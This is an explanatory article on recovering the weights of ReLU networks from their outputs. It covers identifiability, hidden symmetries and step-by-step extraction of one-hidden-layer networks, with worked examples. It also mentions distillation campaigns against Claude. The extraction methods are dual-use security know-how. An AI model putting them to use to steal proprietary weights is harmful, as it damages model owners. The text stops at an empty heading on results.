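# Recovering the weights of piecewise linear neural networks and using them to understand what the networks do

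## What is a piecewise linear neural network, and how do its outputs depend on its weights?

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the entries on a loan application, into one or more output numbers. The function depends on many constants, called weights and biases, which training adjusts until the function fits a collection of examples. In a piecewise linear network, the input space divides into finitely many pieces, and on each piece the output is exactly a linear function of the input plus a constant. The weights and biases determine the boundaries between pieces, so someone who can send inputs to the network and see the outputs can look for these boundaries and try to work out the weights from them.

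In the early 1990s, cryptographers and mathematicians posed the problem of recovering a network's weights, according to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Most work on it is security research on whether an outsider can steal a network and how much effort that takes. Interpretability researchers, in a separate literature, start with known weights and try to work out what the network does. Both groups rely on the same few facts about piecewise linear functions, but few studies have recovered a network's weights and then used them to understand the network.

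### From weights to a linear formula

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, call it the most widespread activation function in modern deep networks. A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same inputs, and a network chains layers so that the outputs of one become the inputs of the next. All layers but the last are called hidden layers. The last layer usually has no ReLU and outputs its sums directly.

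Write W₁ for the matrix of the first layer's weights, with one row per neuron, b₁ for the list of its biases, and so on for later layers. A network with two hidden layers is then

f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where ReLU acts on each entry separately. Without the two ReLUs the expression would multiply out to a single linear formula, and the same would be true of a hundred layers.

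A neuron is active at a given input to the network if the sum going into its ReLU is positive, and inactive if that sum is negative. The list of which neurons are active is the activation pattern. Given the pattern, nobody needs the "max" in ReLU any more: an active neuron multiplies its sum by 1 and an inactive one multiplies it by 0. Put these ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix D₁ for the first hidden layer and D₂ for the second, with zeros everywhere else, and the network turns into

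f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + c, where c = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

This is the local linear model, the formula that the network follows near x. Each further hidden layer adds one more W and one more D on the left of the product. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) use the formula to extract weights in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) prove it as a theorem so that they can break a credit-risk network into ordinary linear models whose coefficients a person can inspect. For both purposes, it matters that an inactive neuron's zero in D removes its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights from the formula, so changing those numbers a little would not change the output at x.

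The slope of f is the product W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. The W's are fixed, so the slope can change only where a diagonal entry of D₁ or D₂ switches between 0 and 1. A neuron's sum varies continuously with x, so it must pass through zero to change sign. An input at which some neuron's sum is exactly zero is called a critical point. Near any other input, every D stays fixed and the network is exactly linear. The output is continuous at critical points too, because a neuron contributes nothing just before it switches on and almost nothing just after.

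The converse has exceptions, because a neuron can switch without affecting the output, for instance where every neuron in a later layer is inactive. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, therefore distinguish activation regions (one pattern each) from linear regions, though they also show that the two counts are very similar for generic weights. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) assumes that these exceptions don't occur. A linear region usually means a connected set of inputs on which the network follows one linear formula, but Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in use. One of their example networks, with six hidden neurons, has seven, five, four or three regions depending on the definition.

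### A network with two hidden neurons

Take a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 0.5.

The rows of W₁ are (2, −1) and (1, 2), the biases are 1 and −2, and the output layer has weights 3 and −2 and bias 0.5. Each neuron is either active or inactive, which gives four cases. If only the first is active, f = 3(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 0.5, and if only the second is, f = −2(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 0.5. With both active the two terms add. Multiplied out:

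| First neuron | Second neuron | Local linear model | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0.5 | (0, 0) |
| active | inactive | 6x₁ − 3x₂ + 3.5 | (6, −3) |
| inactive | active | −2x₁ − 4x₂ + 4.5 | (−2, −4) |
| active | active | 4x₁ − 7x₂ + 7.5 | (4, −7) |

The critical points of the first neuron form the line x₂ = 2x₁ + 1, and those of the second form the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. The lines cross at (0, 1) and divide the plane into the four linear regions. Crossing the first line anywhere changes the slope by (6, −3). The slope goes from (0, 0) to (6, −3) where the second neuron is inactive, and from (−2, −4) to (4, −7) where it is active. This change equals the first neuron's incoming weights, (2, −1), times its outgoing weight, 3, and recovery methods start from such changes.

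It helps that even a network with many regions has few jumps. Hanin and Rolnick give the standard count for one hidden layer, which is that m neurons in general position with n inputs produce C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n) regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For two neurons and two inputs, that is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum is 2 to the power m, so a network with 784 inputs (a 28-by-28 image) and 32 hidden neurons has over four billion regions. (For arbitrary weights, Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is intractable even with one hidden layer.) Yet 25,120 weights and 33 biases determine all of those local linear models, and there are only 32 neuron boundaries to find.

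The network can classify inputs by assigning label 1 if f is positive and label 0 otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes, here f = 0. (With several outputs, one per class, it is where the two largest outputs tie.) In the two regions where the second neuron is inactive, f is at least 0.5, so the boundary does not enter them. Where only the second neuron is active, the boundary is the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2.25. Where both are active, it is 4x₁ − 7x₂ + 7.5 = 0. Substituting the first neuron's line, x₂ = 2x₁ + 1, into x₁ + 2x₂ = 2.25 gives 5x₁ = 0.25, so the first piece meets that line at (0.05, 1.1). The second piece meets it at the same point, since 0.2 − 7.7 + 7.5 = 0. The boundary is therefore a V with its tip on the first neuron's line, where its slope changes from −1/2 on the left to 4/7 on the right.

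Much of the research on label-only recovery relies on points that are both critical and on the decision boundary. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls them dual points, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) calls them intersection points.

If f were the sum going into a neuron in a second hidden layer, the V would be that neuron's boundary, the set of its critical points. Balestriero and colleagues describe the general case, in which the boundary of a neuron in a later layer is a flat sheet that folds each time it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. Sudjianto and colleagues work through a toy network with two inputs and hidden layers of two and four neurons. The first layer cuts the input square into four parts. The second layer cuts the part where both first-layer neurons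 are active into 11 pieces. It leaves the part where both are inactive whole, with a constant output. The network has 22 regions in total, fewer than the 64 conceivable activation patterns of its six neurons.

### What an outsider gets back from a query

A query is one input sent to a network together with the answer that comes back. How much the answer contains varies a great deal between settings. For the example network and the input (1, 1), where both neurons are active:

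| Access | What the outsider has |
|---|---|
| The weights themselves | all nine numbers, with no query |
| Gradients | the output 4.5 and the slope (4, −7) |
| Raw outputs | 4.5 |
| Scores | about 0.989 |
| Labels only | 1 |

A score is a raw output z mapped into the range from 0 to 1, here by the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of score, depending on whether the answer includes the score of the top class, the top few classes or all classes. With one output and full precision, the raw output can be calculated exactly from the score. If the score is rounded to 0.99, we know only that the raw output is near 4.6.

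Companies may reveal gradients by accident when they explain a model's predictions. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, point out that explanations commonly show how strongly each input affects the prediction, and that the most basic explanation of this kind is the gradient. For a purely linear model, a single gradient is the complete list of weights. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, cites a result from Milli and colleagues in which 10 gradient queries were enough to make a copy of an image classifier with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries. Raw outputs give the same information as gradients but take more queries. In the example, queries at (1, 1), (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) return 4.5, 4.54 and 4.43, and dividing the differences by 0.01 gives the slope (4, −7). This method takes one query at the starting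 point and one more for each input coordinate, so a network with two inputs needs 3 queries and one with 784 inputs needs 785.

The drop from raw outputs to labels is much steeper. Ito and colleagues note that multiplying all raw outputs by the same positive number changes no label, and neither does adding the same function to all of them. Labels can hide more than that. Consider

g(x₁, x₂) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + 2.5.

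The network g has a different bias in its second neuron, and at (0, 0) it outputs 5.5 where f outputs 3.5. But f and g are equal wherever x₁ + 2x₂ is at least 2, and both are positive everywhere else, so no query that returns only the label can tell them apart.

Some people have a network's weights because the owner published them or handed them over for inspection. Others get them by breaking in. In November 2026, the AI company Fireworks AI confirmed that intruders had gained access to incomplete model weights (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*).

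### An accurate copy, a faithful copy and the weights

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, classify ways of copying a network by what counts as success. The least demanding aim is accuracy, which means that the copy does the task as well as the original. The usual method is to train a new network on the original's answers. Large language models have become targets of this method, which is then called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three AI laboratories that generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, three US agencies issued a warning about six China-based firms, which eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarizes.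 Training on a network's answers transfers its abilities but does not recover its weights.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a copy gives the same answer as the original. A faithful copy repeats the original's mistakes, so fidelity conflicts with accuracy whenever the original is wrong. Training is a poor way to achieve high fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for small pictures of clothing. Even the copies given the original's starting weights and order of training examples agreed with it on only 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of uniformly random inputs. A thief who wants a clothing classifier may not care about random inputs, but someone looking for behaviour that the test images never bring out needs a copy that is also faithful outside the test set.

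A fidelity figure also means little without the set of inputs used to measure it. Suppose every test input for the example network has x₁ below zero. The two neurons are never both active on these inputs, so a copy with no neurons, just the formula −2x₁ − 4x₂ + 4.5, gives the same label as f on all of them and has 100% fidelity. But at (1, 1) the copy outputs −1.5, while f outputs 4.5.

A functionally equivalent copy of a network gives the same output as the original on every input, up to a stated error. Carlini and colleagues allow the outputs to differ by more than ε on at most a fraction δ of the inputs. The direct way to make such a copy is to recover the weights. One can rescale or reorder hidden neurons without changing any output, so "the weights" always means the weights up to such changes.

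Thieves want a network's weights to save the cost of training. Attackers want them because they make it easier to craft inputs that fool the network or to extract private training data from it. Auditors and interpretability researchers want them to find out what the network does on inputs that nobody has tried.

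## Do a network's outputs determine its weights?

Infinitely many settings of a network's weights give the same output on every possible input, so the outputs cannot determine the weights exactly. For some networks, the outputs determine everything except the order and scale of the neurons. For others, more is undetermined, sometimes including which side of its boundary a neuron is active on.

### Reordering and rescaling

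The example network from the previous section was

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 0.5.

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change the network's outputs, as long as each neuron keeps its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. This is because the next layer sums the neurons' contributions, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. A layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, all with the same outputs.

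Rescaling is possible because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) whenever c is greater than 0. One can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c, and the two changes cancel. Here is the first neuron at the input (1, 1), in its original form, with c = 10 and with c = −1:

| First neuron with its outgoing weight | Sum going into the ReLU | After the ReLU | Contribution to f |
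|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.3 ReLU(20x₁ − 10x₂ + 10) | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| −3 ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ − 1) | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The negative factor fails because the ReLU sets the sum to zero before the outgoing weight can restore its sign. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) explains that reversing the signs of a neuron's weights and bias leaves its boundary in place but swaps the active and inactive sides. So the boundary alone gives the neuron's incoming weights and bias up to a common nonzero factor. The weights up to this factor are called the neuron's signature, and the position of the boundary then fixes the bias. Finding which side is active is a separate task called sign recovery.

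The activation function determines which changes to the weights leave the outputs unchanged. In 1994 Charles Fefferman studied networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. According to the summary in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026), he gave conditions under which the outputs determine the architecture and the weights up to the standard symmetries. For tanh, flipping all the signs at a neuron preserves the outputs, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), but rescaling does not. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) notes that tanh networks have only symmetries within a single layer. The question is harder for ReLU networks because they also have symmetries that involve several layers.

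### What the bends in the boundaries show

David Rolnick and Konrad Körding proved the central theorem for ReLU networks in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*. It has two conditions. First, the network's linear formula must change at every neuron boundary, so that every boundary can be detected from the outputs. Second, whenever one neuron feeds into another, their boundaries must cross somewhere. If both hold, the arrangement of linear regions determines the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to reordering and rescaling. There are exceptions, but the probability of drawing such weights at random is zero.

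The proof relies on how boundaries bend. A deeper neuron's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's, because the slope of the deeper neuron's sum changes when the earlier neuron switches on or off. The earlier neuron's boundary stays straight at the crossing because its sum doesn't depend on the deeper neuron. So if one of two crossing boundaries bends, it belongs to the deeper neuron, and if neither bends, both neurons are in the same layer. This is enough to sort the neurons into layers.

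The bend also gives the weight between the two neurons. Suppose that f is the sum going into a neuron in a second hidden layer. The neuron's boundary is then the V from the previous section, with x₁ + 2x₂ = 2.25 to the left of the first neuron's line and 4x₁ − 7x₂ + 7.5 = 0 to the right. A line shows the direction of the sum's slope but not its size. The slope is therefore some multiple of (1, 2) on the left and some multiple of (4, −7) on the right. Rescaling lets us choose the size on one side, so take (−1, −2) for the left. At the crossing, only the first neuron switches, and its incoming weights are (2, −1). The slope must change by w(2, −1), where w is the weight we want:

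c(4, −7) − (−1, −2) = w(2, −1).

Solving these two equations gives c = 0.5 and w = 1.5. On the left, only the other first-layer neuron is active. Its incoming weights are (1, 2), so its weight into the deeper neuron must be −1. The true weights are 3 and −2, twice the 1.5 and −1 we found, and rescaling accounts for the factor of two.

If we had chosen (1, 2) for the left, both weights would have had the opposite sign. Rolnick and Körding use the next hidden layer's boundaries to determine the signs of each layer. Later researchers found a gap in this approach at the last hidden layer, which has no hidden layer after it.

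The gap comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Flip a neuron's incoming weights and bias but leave its outgoing weight alone, and the boundary and the change of slope across it both stay the same. The output changes only by a linear function. If several neurons flip together, their linear functions may cancel. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with three neurons:

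ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

The three sums inside the first line's ReLUs add up to −4 at every input, and changing the output bias from −6 to −10 compensates for this. The two networks therefore give the same output at every input, though no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. The example contradicts a version of the theorem stated in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023). But it depends on an exact coincidence. Ramakrishnan proves that in a network with one hidden layer, an arbitrarily small change to the weights is enough to make reordering and rescaling the only ways to change the weights further without changing the outputs.

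Grillo and Montúfar point out a second limitation. The theorem compares a network only with others that also meet its conditions, so a network that breaks them could still have the same outputs. They remove both limitations for a large class of networks. For any architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer, they show that a region of weight space with positive volume consists of networks whose outputs determine their weights up to reordering and rescaling. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert had proved a similar but weaker result in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (2020) for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. Grigsby and colleagues had used the theorem of Rolnick and Körding to cover networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input.

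The result of Grillo and Montúfar takes the architecture as given. Without that, even the depth can be ambiguous. Zhang and Bölcskei give the example

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

where the left side has two hidden layers and the right side has one. Both sides are 0 for negative x, equal to x between 0 and 1, and 1 after that.

### Hidden symmetries

Grigsby and colleagues use "hidden symmetry" to mean any change of weights, other than reordering and rescaling neurons, that leaves the network's function the same. Many hidden symmetries don't depend on an exact coincidence among the weights, and small examples are easy to build.

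The simplest case is a dead neuron, which no input activates. Neurons after the first hidden layer receive only ReLU outputs, which are never negative. If a and b are two such outputs, a neuron that applies ReLU to −a − 2b − 1 is always inactive. Changing its outgoing weights doesn't affect the network's outputs, and neither does changing its incoming weights as long as the neuron stays inactive.

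A neuron can also be alive while one of its weights does nothing. Take a network with one input x and a second-layer neuron

ReLU(w ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1).

When x is positive and w is zero or less, the sum is negative, so the neuron is inactive. When x is negative, the first-layer neuron ReLU(x) outputs zero, so w has no effect. The function is therefore the same for w = −1 and w = −100. The two neurons that w connects are never active together, and *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* gives this as a case in which no method could recover the weight.

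An earlier layer's boundary has no effect on the outputs wherever every neuron in a later layer is inactive, so later layers can hide a whole boundary. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) covers networks with two hidden layers and weights in general position. It shows that if some second-layer neuron is active at even one point of a first-layer boundary, then every such network with the same architecture and outputs has that boundary too.

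Always-active neurons cause a different problem. They have no boundary, so they add only a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, and several of them can share out that function in many ways. Grillo and Montúfar show that this can happen even when no neuron is superfluous, so trimming a network to its smallest size does not always make its weights unique. An always-active neuron can also compensate for a flipped sign elsewhere, as Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe. For example, for all a and b that are zero or greater,

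ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(a + 2b + 1) = ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(2a + b + 1).

At a = 3 and b = 1, the left side is 2 + 6 and the right side is 0 + 8. Unlike Ramakrishnan's example, this one still works after small changes to the weights, because the always-active neuron can be adjusted to compensate.

All of this assumes that we know the outputs on every real-valued input. If x is a pixel's brightness and can only lie between 0 and 1, then ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is just x, because the second neuron always outputs 0. Restricting the inputs can leave more of the weights undetermined, but never fewer.

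### How common hidden symmetries are

Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often randomly initialized networks are free of hidden symmetries. They computed how the output at many random inputs responds to a small change in each weight and bias, and counted how many of these responses are independent of one another. Rescaling uses up one degree of freedom per hidden neuron, so the count can be at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. A network that falls short of this maximum has some further freedom. They drew 5,000 networks for each architecture, with as many inputs as neurons per hidden layer. These are the shares that reached the maximum:

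| Inputs and neurons per hidden layer | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Depth makes hidden symmetries much more common. Width appears to make them less common, but only when the number of inputs grows with it. With the inputs fixed at five, the share of networks without hidden symmetries fell slightly as the hidden layers got wider.

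A network misses the maximum if even one weight is free, and its other weights may still be recoverable, so these figures don't mean that recovery fails for 99% of the deepest, narrowest networks. When Rolnick and Körding tried their algorithm on second layers, it sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights but still found the rest accurately. The count can also understate how much the outputs determine, because it may miss the effect of a neuron that is active only on rare inputs. It can overstate this too, because it cannot detect an isolated alternative, such as a sign flip, that no series of small changes reaches. Most importantly, the networks were tiny and untrained. Grigsby and colleagues left the effect of training to future work, and Grillo and Montúfar still list the size of the identifiable set as an open question.

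### What a single weight can tell a reader

To judge an input's effect through a neuron, we have to multiply the neuron's weight on that input by its outgoing weight. A large incoming weight alone doesn't show that the input is important. In the table at the start of this section, the first neuron's weight on x₁ is 2 in one row and 20 in the next, but the network's outputs are the same, and so is the product, 3 × 2 = 0.3 × 20 = 6. In a deeper network, we multiply all the weights along a path from input to output. Rescaling also preserves the ratios among one neuron's incoming weights and the position of its boundary. Even so, the weight w above could be −100 and have no effect on any output, and we could see this only by checking when the two neurons are active.

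The signs of weights are more reliable than their sizes because rescaling never changes them, but hidden symmetries can change them. In the equation with a and b, one network has a neuron that responds when a exceeds b, and the other has a neuron that responds when b exceeds a. A researcher who labelled neurons by what activates them would give these two neurons opposite labels, even though the networks always produce the same outputs. A neuron's layer can also be ambiguous. Grillo and Montúfar describe a function of two inputs whose slope changes along three rays that meet at a point. For each ray, they give a network in which that ray comes from the first layer and the other two come from the second. This ambiguity requires special weights. For weights in general position, the bends determine which of two crossing boundaries is deeper.

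The ambiguity gives someone who has the original weights a reason to describe neurons by their boundaries and their effect on the output, but they can still see which neurons the network contains. Someone who has recovered the weights from outputs can apply their findings about the function to the original network, to the accuracy of the recovery. But their findings about a single neuron may hold only for the recovered copy, unless they can rule out hidden symmetries.

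## How are the weights of a network with one hidden layer recovered?

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron has a straight boundary, and crossing it at any point changes the slope of the output by the same amount. Recovering the weights therefore starts with finding a critical point for each neuron, meaning an input on its boundary, and measuring the change of slope there. A few more queries determine the output layer and the side of each boundary on which the neuron is active.

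Milli and colleagues worked out this method in 2018 for an outsider who receives gradients. They also proved that differences between raw outputs could replace the gradients, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and they never ran the algorithm. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) produced the first working implementation in *High-Fidelity Extraction of Neural Network Models*, an early version of their paper on high accuracy and high fidelity. Jagielski and Papernot (2020) say in a blog post, *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’*, that the new implementation searches for critical points faster, uses a simpler test for a neuron's active side and, most importantly, tolerates the rounding errors of 64-bit numbers.

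We can follow the steps on the example network,

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 0.5,

as an outsider who sees only the numbers that f returns.

### Searching a line for critical points

Choose a starting point u and a direction v at random, and query points of the form u + tv for different values of t. If a neuron has incoming weights w and bias b, its sum at such a point is

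w·(u + tv) + b = (w·v)t + (w·u + b),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. This is a linear function of the single number t, so it passes through zero exactly once unless w·v happens to be zero, which has probability zero for a random direction. One line therefore contains exactly one critical point for every neuron, however many inputs the network has.

Some of these points may be far from t = 0. Jagielski and colleagues let t vary between −h² and h², where h is the number of hidden neurons. They took this range from the analysis of Milli and colleagues, which covers neurons without biases. For such neurons, the probability that at least one neuron's critical point lies outside the range is at most 2/(πh), or about 2% for 32 neurons.

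For the example, take u = (−4, −2) and v = (3, 1). The two neurons' sums along this line are 5t − 5 and 5t − 10, so the output is

3 ReLU(5t − 5) − 2 ReLU(5t − 10) + 0.5.

Its slope in t is 0 up to t = 1, then 15 up to t = 2, and 5 after that. The outsider doesn't know the formula and has to find the values 1 and 2 from queries.

Milli and colleagues use binary search to locate a critical point. They compare the slope at the left end of an interval with the slope in the middle, then continue in the left half if the two differ and in the right half otherwise. Each halving adds only one binary digit to the position of the critical point. Jagielski and colleagues noticed that they could stop halving as soon as an interval contains a single critical point. The output on such an interval consists of two straight pieces, which meet at the critical point and can be determined with two queries at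 each end. A fifth query checks the output at the calculated meeting point. If it doesn't match the calculated value, the interval contains more than one critical point and needs splitting. Once an interval contains only one, these five queries give its position to more than 20 binary digits.

On the interval from t = 0 to t = 3, the end pieces are y = 0.5 and y = 5t + 5.5. They meet at t = −1, which is outside the interval, so we split the interval at t = 1.5. In the left half, y = 0.5 and y = 15t − 14.5 meet at t = 1. In the right half, y = 15t − 14.5 and y = 5t + 5.5 meet at t = 2. The network's outputs at these points are 0.5 and 15.5, as predicted, so the two critical points are (−1, −1) and (2, 0).

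The check can fail. If we had started with the interval from −4 to 4, the end pieces would still meet at t = −1, which is now inside the interval, and the output there really is 0.5. We would have accepted a point where no neuron switches and missed both points where one does. Carlini and colleagues, who use a refined version of the same search, point out that such errors are possible but found them to be rare. We can easily catch this one by comparing the slopes just before and just after the candidate, which are both zero at t = −1. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, use this comparison to distinguish critical points from other inputs.

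A more serious problem arises when distant pieces have the same slope. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give the example

ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ) − ReLU(2x − 2a − δ),

which is zero except for a small bump of width δ that starts at a. Unless one of the queries lands on the bump, every slope is zero and the search has no reason to go left or right. The number of queries needed to find the bump grows at least in proportion to 1/δ. Their own algorithm handles every network with one hidden layer in polynomial time, but the result is an approximation that is accurate on average over normally distributed inputs, and it need not have the original's weights. This matters for auditing, because behaviour confined to a tiny part of the input space is just what an auditor might be looking for.

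### From a change of slope to incoming weights

Write the network as

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₕ ReLU(wₕ·x + bₕ) + c,

where each a is an outgoing weight. Away from critical points, the slope is the sum of aₖwₖ over the active neurons. Now take a critical point of neuron i at which no other neuron's sum is zero. A small enough step in any direction cannot switch another neuron, so the others contribute the same total S to the slope on both sides of the boundary. The slope is S + aᵢwᵢ on the active side and S on the inactive side, and

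(S + aᵢwᵢ) − S = aᵢwᵢ.

S cancels when we subtract one slope from the other, so we don't need to know it, even if it combines thousands of unknown weights. At (2, 0), for instance, the first neuron is active on both sides of the second neuron's boundary and contributes (6, −3) to the slope. Crossing the boundary changes the slope from (6, −3) to (4, −7). The difference, (−2, −4), is the second neuron's outgoing weight, −2, times its incoming weights, (1, 2).

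With gradient access, one query on each side of the boundary is enough to find this difference, up to its sign. With raw outputs, Jagielski and colleagues measure it one input at a time, by querying a point a short step before the critical point and another a short step after it. Here are the outputs around (−1, −1) with a step of 0.1:

| Direction | One step back | At the critical point | One step forward | Change of slope |
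|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3 |

The true jump from the inactive to the active side is (6, −3), but the second row gives 3 because increasing x₂ switches the neuron off. Measurements along single inputs therefore give only the relative sizes of the incoming weights, not their signs. If the two weights had the same sign, their effects along the diagonal in the third row would add up to 9. The measured value is 3, so the signs are opposite, and the jump is either (6, −3) or (−6, 3).

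We could avoid this detour by measuring the complete slope at one fixed point on each side. Carlini and colleagues explain that this requires two step sizes, one to get away from the boundary and a much smaller one to measure the slope, and that small steps make rounding errors worse. If the network rounds its outputs to three decimal places, rounding can change the measured jump by up to 0.02 with a step of 0.1, and by up to 2 with a step of 0.001. Larger steps, however, may cross another neuron's boundary.

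Every entry of the jump is still multiplied by the same unknown outgoing weight, so dividing by the first entry removes it. This gives (1, −0.5), the first neuron's incoming weights up to a common factor. At (2, 0), the changes along the two inputs are −2 and −4, and the change along the diagonal is −6. Since −6 is the sum of the other two changes, the weights have the same sign, and dividing both changes by the first gives (1, 2).

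The last part of each signature is the bias, which can be found by setting the neuron's sum to zero at its critical point. For the first neuron, 1 × (−1) − 0.5 × (−1) + b = 0, so b = 0.5. For the second, 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 + b = 0, so b = −2.

### The active side and the output layer

The first neuron could be ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5) or ReLU(−x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5), since both have the same boundary. To decide between them, we move away from the critical point in a direction that changes only this neuron's sum. The direction (0.4, −0.2) works because it changes the second neuron's sum by 0.4 + 2 × (−0.2) = 0. Moving from (−1, −1) to (−0.6, −1.2) changes the output from 0.5 to 3.5, while moving the other way, to (−1.4, −0.8), leaves it at 0.5. The first neuron is therefore active on the side towards (−0.6, −1.2), where x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5 is positive, so the first form is right. For the second neuron, moving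 by (0.2, 0.4) from (2, 0) changes the output from 15.5 to 13.5, and the opposite move leaves it unchanged, so (1, 2) also has the right sign.

Carlini and colleagues run the test this way, at each neuron's own critical point. Jagielski and colleagues start all their tests from one point where every neuron's sum is zero, (0, 1) in the example. Milli and colleagues set up 2h linear equations that include every neuron in both orientations, and the solution gives each neuron's wrong orientation a coefficient of zero.

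All of these tests require the neurons' incoming weights to be linearly independent, meaning that no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others'. Otherwise there may be no direction that changes one neuron's sum without changing the others. Linear independence also rules out having more hidden neurons than inputs. The condition is easy to meet with 784 inputs and 512 neurons, but impossible with two inputs and three neurons.

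For wider networks, Carlini and colleagues try every combination of signs, which takes 2ʰ attempts. Daniely and Granot choose any orientation for each neuron and correct for wrong choices by adding a linear function of the inputs, since flipping a neuron changes the output only by such a function. If we had the first neuron the wrong way round, we could still write the example as

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 6x₁ − 3x₂ + 3.5.

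This copy equals f at every input, but it gives no information about when the original's first neuron is active. Their algorithm works for any finite width, except on a set of weights with probability zero. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) also removes the limit on width, under other conditions, for recovering a small Transformer (the kind of network behind large language models) that contains one ReLU layer.

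Once the hidden layer is complete, we can calculate its outputs for any input, and the network's output is a linear function of them:

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5) + a₂ ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + c.

Earlier queries are enough to find the three unknowns. At (−1, −1), both neurons output 0 and f is 0.5, so c = 0.5. At (−0.6, −1.2), they output 0.5 and 0 and f is 3.5, so a₁ = 6. At (2.2, 0.4), they output 2.5 and 1 and f is 13.5, so a₂ = −2. The recovered network is

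6 ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 0.5,

which is the original with the first neuron rescaled by a factor of two.

Because the outputs are rounded, no choice of weights fits every query exactly. Jagielski and colleagues therefore use least squares, choosing the output weights and bias that minimize the sum of the squared errors over many queries. They reuse the queries from the search for critical points, so this step needs no new ones. If a network has ten outputs, one for each class, the same calculation gives all ten sets of output weights.

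### Results on trained networks

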